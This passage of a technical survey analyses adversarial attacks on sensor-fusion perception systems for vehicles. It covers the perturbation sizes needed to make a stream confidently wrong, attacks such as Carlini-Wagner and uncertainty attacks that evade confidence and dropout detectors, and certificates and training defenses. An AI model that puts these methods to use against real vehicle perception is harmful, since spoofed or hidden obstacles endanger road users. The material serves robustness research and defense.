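In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) compared this kind of estimate with the smallest change that actually fooled a network on handwritten digits. The two agreed closely when that change was small. They also found that in more than 95 percent of successful one-step attacks, the second most likely class was the first to overtake the true one. An attacker who needs a particular error may therefore need a larger perturbation than m/g suggests for errors in general. For example, if the camera's classifier ranks "cyclist"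 second for a pedestrian, "pedestrian" leads "empty road" by a larger margin than it leads "cyclist".

### What the clean streams add

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding margins. If N streams each favor the pedestrian by m, the fused margin is Nm, and an attacker who controls one stream has to remove all of it through that stream:

extra cost of trust = (Nm/g) / (m/g) = N

To fool the fused output with three streams and the numbers above, the attacker has to move one stream from a margin of 4 for the pedestrian to a margin of 8 against. This takes a perturbation of 0.015, three times what it takes to fool that stream alone. The stream then reports an empty road with 99.97 percent confidence, so attacking the fused output also produces high confidence in the attacked stream.

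When the margins differ, the required perturbation grows by a factor equal to the fused margin divided by the attacked stream's own margin. This factor is only 1.25 for a camera that supplies 80 percent of the fused margin, but 5 for a radar that supplies the other 20 percent. Real systems can be this lopsided. Zhou and colleagues found that the camera-radar networks they tested depended strongly on camera features. They attribute the smaller effect of radar attacks partly to the filtering and confidence weighting of radar data before fusion.

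Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, prove a similar result for two streams whose raw scores the system combines with weights w₁ and w₂. The smallest change that can flip the fused answer is at least

(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / √((w₁g₁)² + (w₂g₂)²)

Here g₁ and g₂ are Lipschitz constants, the steepest slopes the two margins can have. If the attacker changes only the first stream, the second term under the root drops out. With equal weights and margins, the bound is then 2m/g, which matches the factor N for two streams. For networks with a separate encoder for each stream, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGG*, derive a guaranteed radius that also relates the streams' Lipschitz constants to the classification margin.

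Gong and colleagues' proof uses the same fusion weights before and after the attack, although they also apply their training method to systems whose weights change with the input. *CLARGA* (2025), which describes an attention-based fusion network, limits the effect of losing one stream in proportion to that stream's weight, but also treats the attention scores as fixed. An attacker seeking trust, however, tries to change these weights. Suppose two streams start with equal weights and margins of 4, and the attack also raises the corrupted stream's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. That stream then has to favor the wrong answer by only 1, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The required perturbation is (4 + 1)/800 = 0.00625, and the factor by which gaining trust increases it falls from 2 to 1.25, provided that raising the weight requires no additional perturbation.

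### Where the estimate breaks down

Networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a digit along an attack direction and found that the raw scores changed linearly over long stretches and the predictions became extreme at large distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that attack directions cross more boundaries between linear pieces than random directions do, and concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. This finding rules out exact linearity but not a rough linear estimate, because the scores can stay nearly linear across many boundaries if the slope changes little at each one. If the slope doubled after the prediction flipped, the multiple for 99 percent confidence would be 1.57 instead of 2.15.

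The slope also differs between inputs and between networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that the margin predicts an input's distance from the nearest error well in some robustly trained models and poorly in others. An attacker may therefore need only a small perturbation even when a stream has a large margin.

Streams are not independent when they carry data from the same sensor. If two of three streams come from the same LiDAR, and one change to its data moves both equally, the attacker removes a margin of 3m at a slope of 2g. This takes a perturbation of 1.5m/g, half the 3m/g that the number of streams suggests.

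In a jointly trained network, the slope of the fused output can also differ from the slope of a stand-alone detector. The perturbation needed to fool the fused system, relative to the stand-alone detector, is then the ratio of the fused margin to the stand-alone margin, multiplied by the stand-alone slope and divided by the fused slope. If joint training doubles the margin but triples the sensitivity to LiDAR, the result is 0.67, and the fused system is easier to fool than LiDAR alone.

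### Why the extra cost disappears in fixed-budget tests

*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, divides them into two families. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack makes the model as wrong as it can within a set limit on the change. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls minimum-norm attacks "zero-confidence" because their results usually lie on the boundary between two classes.

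Fixed-budget attacks usually maximize the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 at the decision boundary and keeps rising beyond it. Once the wrong class has a large logit lead, each unit added to that lead raises the loss by almost 1. Maximizing the loss therefore favors increasing the lead even after the prediction flips.

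A common perturbation budget for images is 8/255, or 0.031. In the running example, causing an error takes 0.005, which leaves 84 percent of the budget. When the attacker has used the rest, the wrong class leads by 21, and the true class has a probability of less than one in a billion. This confidence takes extra perturbation, but the test doesn't show how much, because the budget was far larger than an error required.

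A fixed budget can also hide how much extra perturbation fusion requires. Overturning six equally confident streams takes 6 × 0.005 = 0.030, so a budget of 0.031 is enough. In a test at that budget, an attack would succeed against one stream and against all six, even though the second attack needs six times the change. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues, who fixed their budgets, found that one perturbed stream can outweigh two clean ones.

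An attacker may still have good reason to use the whole budget. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) explains that high-confidence examples need larger changes but tend to work better against models other than the one used to make them. An attacker who has a copy of the LiDAR detector but doesn't know the fusion rule can treat the extra confidence as a safety margin.

### Confidence without limit

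The linear estimate puts no ceiling on confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for a large class of networks there is none. Their argument has four steps:

- A network built from ReLU units and ordinary linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores are exactly linear.
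- Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the path can't return to one it has left, and since their number is finite, it eventually stays in one region for good.
- Within that region, the lead of the top class over every other class grows in proportion to α.
- The probability of the top class therefore approaches 1.

The proof needs only mild conditions, mainly that no two classes have identical weights in a region. Dividing all raw scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means α must be larger. An evidential network that uses ReLU to produce its evidence has the same problem. If any class's raw output keeps rising along the path, its evidence grows without limit and the stated uncertainty falls toward zero.

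The theorem guarantees high confidence in some class, which may not be the one the attacker wants. It also needs inputs of unlimited size, whereas pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by scaling up random noise images until the networks were 99.9 percent confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, at least 98.7 percent still produced a confidence above 95 percent. Training the networks to be unsure about noise cut this share to between 0 and 3.4 percent for three of the four, but only to 50 percent for the fourth, which reads house numbers.

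These inputs are noise, so the result doesn't show how much extra perturbation high confidence requires near a real camera image. The result is more worrying for data without a natural maximum, such as the features that cooperating vehicles send each other, unless the receiver limits their size.

High confidence far from the training data comes from the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class when the input is far from all of those examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier fooled such a network on 55 percent of digits, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2 percent. A fusion rule that weights by confidence would have given those mistakes little weight. However, these networks generalize poorly, so they are not a practical replacement.

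### A limit on how fast confidence can change

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee by changing how the system uses its network. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and combines the answers. Earlier versions counted votes for each class, but Kumar and colleagues average the confidence scores.

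If the attacker shifts the input, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the average can change only so fast. The worst case is a network that gives a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. For an average score p, noise of standard deviation σ and a shift of size R, the new average lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. R is the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

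Suppose σ is 0.25 and a clean image of a pedestrian gets an average score of 0.02 for "empty road". No shift smaller than 0.51 can raise that score to 0.5, and none smaller than 1.10 can raise it to 0.99. The ratio of these lower bounds is 2.13, close to the linear estimate, but the shifts an attacker actually needs aren't guaranteed to have the same ratio.

The theorem implies that a 99 percent confident error always needs a perturbation at least 0.58 larger than the smallest one that causes any error, whatever network is inside. A straight line from the clean image to any image with a score of 0.99 has to pass through a point where the score is 0.5. The part before that point is at least as long as the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and by the theorem the part after it is at least 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 long. In a large image, this extra perturbation is small. Spread evenly over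 150,000 values, 0.58 is a change of about 0.4 brightness levels per value.

Kumar and colleagues' second theorem gives tighter limits by using the whole distribution of scores. Suppose every noisy copy scores 0.55. Based on the average alone, some copies could be scoring 1 and others 0, so at σ = 0.25 the class's score is guaranteed to stay above one half only for shifts up to 0.03. The individual scores show that this isn't happening, so the guarantee holds for shifts of any size. In practice, the method counts how many copies exceed each of a series of thresholds, applies the worst-case shift to each threshold, and adds up the results.

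The paper proves upper and lower limits on confidence but tests only the lower one, which shows how far confidence in the right answer can fall. The upper limit matters more when an attacker tries to raise confidence in a wrong answer. The tests used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which seems impractical in a moving car, and the guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The guarantee also doesn't make the confidence accurate, so a network that was overconfident before the attack remains overconfident.

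In one of their experiments, across two image datasets, the size of the change that a prediction could provably withstand had little correlation with the network's confidence in it. A fusion system that weights streams by confidence therefore does not favor the streams that are hardest to attack.

### What a trust score would have to achieve

Many fusion systems effectively use a stream's trust score as a detector, ignoring the stream if the score is too low. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that claiming such a detector works is a strong claim.

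Suppose a detector is robust at distance d, meaning that it accepts and correctly classifies the clean input and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within d of it. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier returns the detector's answer. Otherwise, the classifier searches all inputs within d/2 of the rejected input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that one.

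This classifier is robust at d/2. If the attacker has moved the input by at most d/2, the clean input is within range, so the search will find an accepted input. That input is at most d/2 + d/2 = d from the clean one, so the detector classifies it correctly. The search is far too slow to use, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at d/2 yields a slow detector robust at d.

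Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's claimed accuracy was 75 percent against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy without rejection at 1.45, but the best classifier at that size reached only 30 percent. His main explanation is that most of the detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks. Results for methods with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two well, with 39 percent accuracy for a classifier at 4/255 and 37 percent for a detector at 8/255.

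For a trust score computed from one stream alone, this means that if no classifier can resist changes of size r to that stream, no trust score can reliably detect changes of size 2r. The score can at most double the size of the change an attacker needs to make, compared with the best possible classifier. The gain over the stream's actual classifier, which may be much weaker, may be larger. Tramèr concedes that slow classifiers might turn out to be much more robust than fast ones, in which case a strong detector would be less surprising.

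A check has a better chance of being robust if it compares the stream with clean ones. If the designer knows which stream may be corrupted, the same argument turns the check into a slow fused classifier that also uses the clean streams. That classifier could plausibly be highly robust, because the clean streams may already contain the answer.

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number of LiDAR points added or removed. Tramèr notes that the size of an adversarial patch, a contiguous block of altered pixels, does not obey it.

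### Certificates for confidence and for fused outputs

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can cause a certain failure. The most useful kind for a confidence-weighted system may be the one in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which covers every admissible input that a network classifies with high confidence, not just a set of test inputs. Suppose a network provably keeps the same answer within distance ε of every such input. If an attacked image gets a confident wrong answer, any clean image within ε of it must get the same wrong answer. An attacker would therefore have to change an image by more than ε to turn a right answer into a confident wrong one, even if a much smaller change could produce an unsure wrong answer. The method outperforms earlier ones, which scaled poorly.

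*CalCErt* (2026) instead bounds how far an attack can separate a model's confidence from its accuracy. It needs no retraining and produced usable bounds in tests on 11 medical imaging tasks, but it doesn't cover fusion.

Robustness certificates for models with several input streams mostly concern wrong answers rather than high confidence. *MMCert* (2024) assumes an attacker can change only a limited number of elements in each stream, which would suit injected LiDAR points. *COMMIT* (2024) covers multi-sensor fusion, but only against semantic transformations of the scene, not arbitrary changes to the data. It found that the fusion models it tested were more robust than single-sensor ones.

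*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to attacks that change two kinds of input at once, such as words and pixels. It proves that separate certificates don't simply combine, because an attack can stay within the safe limit for each input and still change the joint decision. A manufacturer that certified its camera and LiDAR detectors separately would therefore have no guarantee for the fused output if an attacker changed both.

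Their experiments use text-and-image safety filters and tabular data, but smoothing treats the model as a black box, so it could also cover a fusion system whose weights change under attack. For a change to one continuous stream, the guaranteed radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where p is the smoothed fused probability of a pedestrian and τ is the level below which the car stops braking. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32 if the car brakes above 0.5 and 0.53 if it brakes above 0.2. The lower threshold raises the attacker's guaranteed minimum cost by two-thirds, at the price of more unnecessary braking.

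## Experiments on single classifiers: wrong and certain at once

A certificate gives a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs, and each successful attack gives an upper bound. Most attack experiments have used image classifiers with a single input. Without a second stream to outweigh, these experiments can't directly measure how much larger a perturbation must be to win a fusion system's trust, but they can measure how much larger it must be to make a classifier confidently wrong instead of just wrong.

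### An attack with a confidence setting

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed an attack that lets the attacker choose how confident the wrong answer should be. For an image x and a wrong class t, it looks for the altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z(other) − Z(t), −κ)

Z(t) is the raw score of class t on the altered image, and Z(other) is the highest raw score of any other class. The first term keeps the change small. The second term falls as Z(t) rises relative to Z(other), until Z(t) is larger by κ. A wider gap doesn't lower the term any further, so the rest of the search only shrinks the change. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack tries a range of values for it.

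With κ = 0, the altered image lies just across the decision boundary. With κ = 5, class t has to lead by 5, which means a confidence of 99.3 percent if there are two classes. If there are ten, the confidence is at least 94 percent, because all nine others could be tied 5 behind. With κ = 10 and ten classes, it is at least 99.96 percent.

At κ = 0 the attack succeeded on every image in three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). When the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, the mean ℓ₂ distance between the original and altered images was 1.76 for MNIST, 0.33 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.33 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each color value by about 1.5 levels on a 0–255 scale.

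These distances depend heavily on which wrong class the attacker targets. On CIFAR-10, the mean was 0.17 for the easiest wrong class and 0.51 for the hardest. On ImageNet, it was 0.32 when any wrong class was acceptable and 2.22 when the attacker wanted the least likely class.

### The price of a larger lead

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, ran the same attack at four values of κ. They trained small networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, attacked 1,000 test images at a time, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacked network's accuracy fell to nearly zero every time. The table gives the mean distance for attacks toward a chosen wrong class, with its ratio to the distance at κ = 0 in brackets.

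| κ | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.91 (1.20) | 0.51 (1.54) | 1.77 (1.28) |
| 10 | 2.21 (1.39) | 0.71 (2.12) | 2.13 (1.54) |
| 20 | 2.84 (1.79) | 1.15 (3.47) | 3.40 (2.47) |

A lead of 5, or roughly 99 percent confidence, required changing the input 20 to 54 percent more than an error alone did. A lead of 20, which means odds of almost 500 million to one over the nearest rival class, required 1.8 to 3.5 times as much change as an error alone.

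The linear estimate predicts a multiple of 1 + κ/m, where m is the clean image's margin over the class the attacker wants. It fits the digit results very well, since all three multiples imply a margin of about 25. On CIFAR-10 the implied margin falls from 9.3 to 8.1 as κ rises, so each additional unit of lead requires slightly more distance than the one before. For traffic signs the multiple rises much more steeply between κ = 10 and κ = 20 than it does earlier, though the results at κ = 20 also varied a lot between repetitions. These margins come from fitting the formula to the distances, and direct measurements might differ. They are well above the margin of 4 in the earlier worked example, which explains why 99 percent confidence required a smaller multiple here than the 2.15 calculated there.

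The CIFAR-10 figures also allow a rough guess about fusion, although the experiment did not test it. Suppose a system multiplies the probabilities from several streams, and each clean stream favors the right answer by a margin of 9. To outweigh one clean stream, the attacked stream needs a lead of 9 for the wrong answer. By interpolation, that takes a distance of 0.67, twice the distance needed just to cause an error. Outweighing two clean streams takes a lead of 18 and a distance of about 1.06, or 3.2 times the distance for an error. The linear estimate gives multiples of 2 and 3, so curvature in the network appears to change the theoretical figures only slightly.

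The paper's results for attacks that accept any error are harder to use. On CIFAR-10 the mean distances were 0.16, 0.55, 1.03 and 1.99 as κ increased. From κ = 5 upward, they are larger than the distances for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class. The search must have missed smaller alterations, because an attacker who accepts any error could use the same altered images. On digits the distances barely change with κ, which also suggests an imperfect search. If we take the smaller of the two distances at each setting, a lead of 5 on CIFAR-10 requires about 3.1 times the distance needed for the smallest error (0.510 against 0.163). This ratio is relatively high because so small an alteration is enough to cause an error.

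Researchers disagree about how visible such changes are. Carlini and Wagner describe their CIFAR-10 images at κ = 0 as indistinguishable from the originals, whereas Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi found the change already noticeable at that setting and image quality much worse at higher values of κ. No human inspects a car's camera images, so visibility matters less there than in many other applications.

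### Whether confidence carries over to another network

An attacker who has only a copy of a detector may raise κ in the hope that the altered input also fools the real one. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two digit-recognition networks, each trained on half of the data. They altered images to fool the first network, and the share that also fooled the second rose steadily with κ, coming close to 100 percent at κ = 20.

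They repeated the test with a second network protected by defensive distillation, then a leading defense, and needed κ = 40 for the same result. Distillation divides the raw scores by a constant during training and drops the division afterward. With a constant of 100, the combined size of a network's raw scores grew from an average of 5.8 to 482. A lead of 20 is large in the first network but small in the second, so κ values can't be compared across networks without knowing the scale of their scores.

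Later results were less favorable to the attacker. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi trained 50 networks from different random starting points, altered images to fool one of them, and then classified the images with a network drawn at random. On digits, raising κ from 0 to 20 reduced accuracy from 95 to 60 percent; on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested commercial image-recognition services, including those of Amazon and Baidu, and concluded that κ is "neither a good measurement for the transferability nor a good tool" for increasing it. Attacks transferred better when they used images that the attacker's own network already had difficulty classifying.

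These tests count wrong answers, but a fusion rule would also respond to the second network's confidence. The second network may misclassify an image with low confidence even if the first was almost certain. For an attacker without access to the real detector, a high κ is therefore weak evidence that the fusion system will trust the corrupted stream.

### Passing a test of uncertainty

Lou and colleagues' fusion system, described earlier, runs a detector many times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Feinman and colleagues had proposed a similar score for spotting adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner tested that score and nine other detection methods in a companion paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

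The score sums the variance of each class's probability over 30 runs, and the detector rejects an image if its score is above 0.02. The detector caught 75 percent of ordinary adversarial examples on digits and 95 percent on CIFAR-10. An attacker who aims only to cause a wrong classification will therefore usually leave the classifier uncertain, and a fusion system that weights streams by this kind of uncertainty would give the corrupted stream little influence.

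Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack combined the classifier and the detector in one formula, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the resulting inputs. No value of the constant c worked well because the uncertainty score depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude. Their second attack used raw scores instead. It minimized the sum of the losses from several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, so that all of them would agree on the same wrong class.

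This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time but required larger changes to the images. On digits, the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, a factor of 1.8. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, equivalent to about 5 brightness levels per value, which the paper still calls imperceptible. The paper's explanation is that fooling many random versions of a network resembles fooling an unknown network, which already takes about four times the usual distance on CIFAR-10.

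Most of the other detectors added far less to the attacker's cost:

- Training a network to recognize adversarial examples added about 10 percent on digits and less than 5 percent on CIFAR-10.
- A detector that reads the classifier's inner layers added 34 percent on CIFAR-10.
- A density test, which checks whether an image's features resemble those of training images in the same class, raised the distance on digits from 2.05 to 3.81. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80 percent of adversarial images looked more typical than the originals.

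The dropout score is the most relevant for fusion because real fusion designs use it. But getting a larger fusion weight is a different task from passing a fixed threshold, because the score an attacker needs depends on how certain the clean streams are. A score well above 0.02 may be enough when they are uncertain, as in fog, while even 0.02 may be too high when they are very certain.

Requiring an attack to pass two tests at once can defeat it, at least for a time. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an attack at κ = 0 that passed a density test but failed a confidence test. Raising κ to 5 was meant to get the attack past the confidence test, but then no altered image passed the density test, on either digits or CIFAR-10. Designers should be careful about relying on such a result, because Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout score also failed, and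 a better loss was enough to make it work.

### Adding low uncertainty to high confidence

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the attacker's combined goal as a single problem:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to

confidence in the wrong answer at x + δ > 0.95

uncertainty at x + δ ≤ uncertainty at x

The second condition requires the model's uncertainty to be no higher for the altered input than for the original. Solving the problem without this condition gives the change needed for high confidence alone, so comparing the two solutions shows how much more the input must change to keep uncertainty low as well.

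Grosse and colleagues attacked a Gaussian process classifier, which compares a new input with stored training examples and becomes more uncertain as the input moves away from them. They chose it because its uncertainty varies smoothly. Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible sets of weights, have uncertainty that is too uneven for this kind of search. Gaussian processes scale badly, so each task had only two classes and the model used 750 examples. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation size.

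| Task | High confidence | High confidence and low uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or legitimate email | 0.006 ± 0.010 | 0.008 ± 0.006 | 1.33 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.029 ± 0.011 | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 1.03 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 0.053 ± 0.014 | 0.053 ± 0.014 | 1.00 |

On two further tasks with images of clothes and shoes, the perturbations that met both conditions averaged 0.194 and 0.019. The paper reports no difference between these and the perturbations that met the confidence condition alone. All the attacks produced the wrong answer, but the confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the target.

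Low uncertainty thus added at most a third, though the spam figures are so small that rounding could put the true ratio anywhere from about 1.15 to 1.55. Grosse and colleagues measure this increase from an error that is already 95 percent confident. In the dropout experiments, Carlini and Wagner start from an error of any confidence, so their increase of 1.8 to 5 times also includes what it took to make the error confident.

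Grosse and colleagues attribute the small difference to confidence and uncertainty depending on largely the same input features. That is plausible for a Gaussian process classifier, which computes its confidence partly from its uncertainty and can't easily report 95 percent confidence when its uncertainty is high. A fusion system may estimate uncertainty with a separate network or from other data, such as the density of LiDAR points, so one score can change without the other.

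The altered inputs also fooled a Bayesian neural network, which was often confident and certain in its mistakes. It remained uncertain about many of the mistakes caused by Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network, but this comparison favors the new attack. Grosse and colleagues set κ, the lead that Carlini and Wagner's attack must reach, to only 0.7, which with two classes means a confidence of just 67 percent. The finding that uncertainty can carry over from one kind of model to another doesn't depend on the comparison, but it comes from very small tasks.

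### Lowering uncertainty without causing an error

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, changed the goal. Their overconfidence attack looks for

the δ that minimizes U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where U is the model's uncertainty. Nothing in this formula mentions the right answer. The attack may leave a correct answer in place and make it more certain, or do the same with a mistake. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) had already shown that an attacker can lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones without changing any of them.

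An attacker who wants a fusion system to make a mistake gains nothing from making a correct answer more certain. But a stream can be wrong without an attack. If glare has already made the camera miss a pedestrian, but with low confidence, the attacker only has to raise that confidence. The idea of extra effort to gain trust has no meaning in this case, because causing the error took the attacker no effort.

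Ledda and colleagues compared three versions of the attack on CIFAR-10. The first minimizes the variance between repeated runs of the network. The second, which they call the stabilizing attack, pushes every run toward the class the network already predicts. The third pushes every run toward the most likely wrong class, and is the only one designed to make the network both wrong and certain. The allowed change ranged from 1 to 8 brightness levels per pixel value.

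The first two versions reduced uncertainty without reducing accuracy. In the third, uncertainty rose as the answer flipped from right to wrong, and fell only after the wrong class had a clear lead over the others. Even with a change of 8 levels, the third version did not always reduce uncertainty as much as the stabilizing attack. The initial rise helps a system that weights streams by uncertainty, because an attacker with just enough budget to flip the answer ends up close to the point where the corrupted stream has the least influence.

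Deep ensembles offered less protection than dropout. A deep ensemble is a set of networks, here five, trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their answers serves as the measure of uncertainty. At 8 levels, the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶, against about 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. One likely reason is that an attacker can optimize against the same five networks every time, while dropout keeps drawing new versions of the network. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be more robust but slower.

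Another method, DUQ, stores a typical point for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one both to choose the answer and to measure uncertainty. Moving an image toward the wrong class's typical point therefore changes the answer and lowers the uncertainty at the same time, and the paper concludes that no additional perturbation is necessary.

The attack also works on inputs that a model should not recognize. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, and let the models reject the images they were least certain about. Without an attack, the models rejected most of the unfamiliar images first. When the stabilizing attack changed the unfamiliar images by 8 levels, several models rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. A road has many objects that no training set contains, so attacking unfamiliar inputs may be a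 more realistic way to produce false certainty than making a model mistake a clearly visible pedestrian for something else.

Another test used semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and the attack could change each value by 2 levels. Pushing the whole image toward its most common label, usually the background, lowered the uncertainty everywhere. Pushing it toward a wrong label changed the labels over a large area but left more uncertainty behind. The easier attack may also be the dangerous one, since an attacker might want the network to label a pedestrian as background.

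Unlike these classifiers, an object detector usually has no explicit class for an empty road. It outputs boxes, so a missed pedestrian is a missing box. An attacker can hide someone by lowering the score of every box around that person below the threshold. A late-fusion system then receives no confidence score for the absence, and how it treats a missing box depends on its design. A phantom obstacle, however, needs a box with a high score, so the difficulty of producing a confident error applies more directly to that attack.

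### Training a network to lose confidence

Training might make confident errors harder to cause than they are in ordinary networks. The usual defense, adversarial training, trains a network to classify altered images correctly with full confidence. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead trains networks to lower their confidence as the alteration grows.

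For an altered image whose largest change to any value is d, the training target is a mixture. The right class gets a share λ of the probability, and the network should divide the rest equally among all classes:

λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

ε is the largest change in training, and λ is zero beyond it. If d is a tenth of ε, λ is 0.35, so with ten classes the target for the right class is about 41 percent. At half of ε, λ is 0.001 and the target is practically an even split. The hope is that the network will extend this even split to larger changes it never saw in training, and so give the attacker no confident region to reach.

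Training and testing both need an attack suited to this defense. A standard attack minimizes confidence in the right class, which could leave confidence spread evenly across the wrong ones. Stutz and colleagues' attack maximizes the highest confidence in any wrong class. If a step fails to raise that confidence, the attack undoes it and tries a smaller one.

Stutz and colleagues let a network reject images below a confidence threshold, set so that the network accepted 99 percent of the clean images it classified correctly. They combined seven attacks with many restarts and kept the most confident error for each image. The table shows the error rate, in percent, on images that the network accepted.

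| Dataset and largest change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 (used in training) | 100 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Digits, 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 11.9 |
| House numbers, 0.03 (used in training) | 99.9 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| House numbers, 0.06 | 100 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 (used in training) | 100 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 100 | 93.7 | 92.4 |

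The method made attacks harder on digits and house numbers, especially when the changes were larger than those used in training. It also worked much better against other kinds of change. On house numbers, with a limit on the ℓ₂ distance instead of the largest single change, it cut the error rate from 99.4 to 29.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, it did slightly worse than adversarial training at 0.03, and neither method offered much protection at 0.06. The last two rows matter most here because CIFAR-10's photographs are closer than digits to what a car's camera records.

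Even the better results might not hold against a stronger attack. On house numbers, the best single run against the calibrated network produced an error rate of 23.6 percent, while all the runs combined reached 39.1 percent. The gap was smaller for adversarial training, at 52.1 percent for the best single run and 56.0 percent combined. Because different runs against the calibrated network succeeded on different images, a more thorough search may well find further errors.

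Tramèr's argument about detectors provides a separate check on the calibrated network's result. An error rate of 53 percent at 0.06 on house numbers implies a slow classifier with about 47 percent accuracy at 0.03. A network that Stutz and colleagues trained only on altered images got 52 percent right at 0.03 when it could reject inputs. The calibrated network's result is therefore plausible for this kind of change, unlike many of the detector claims Tramèr examined.

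On house numbers the threshold was about 0.6, so an accepted error could be anywhere between 60 percent confident and almost certain. The exact confidence doesn't matter for a single classifier that must either accept or reject, but it matters a lot for a fusion rule that multiplies probabilities.

This kind of training may suit fusion better than it suits a single classifier. If the network in a camera-only car rejects an image, the car has no classification to use. In a fused system that multiplies probabilities, a camera output that gives every class equal probability has no effect, so the result depends on the LiDAR and radar. An attacker could still exploit the training by making the camera network reject images, which might be enough to hide a hazard that the other sensors can't detect.

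### Robust networks under uncertainty attacks

Adversarial training can change confidence even when nobody designed it to. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, analyzed the case of two classes. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the network's output by β, the output that minimizes the training loss is

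z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network should output 0.74. Adversarial training therefore makes a network underconfident, so an attacker who wants high confidence must raise it by more. The derivation assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which real training may not do.

The experiments covered 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection, with 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The attacks changed pixels by up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Before the attack, accuracy exceeded average confidence in 14 of the CIFAR-10 models and seven of the ImageNet ones, as the theory predicts. After an overconfidence attack, average confidence exceeded accuracy in only five of the CIFAR-10 models and four of the ImageNet ones.

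On ImageNet, overconfidence varied with the type of network. In the four older ResNets, average confidence ended up 12 to 28 percentage points above accuracy. In the four larger and more recent models, two Swin transformers and two ConvNeXt networks, it stayed 1 to 7 points below. This is encouraging for modern perception systems, but the models also differed in their training methods, so size may not be the reason.

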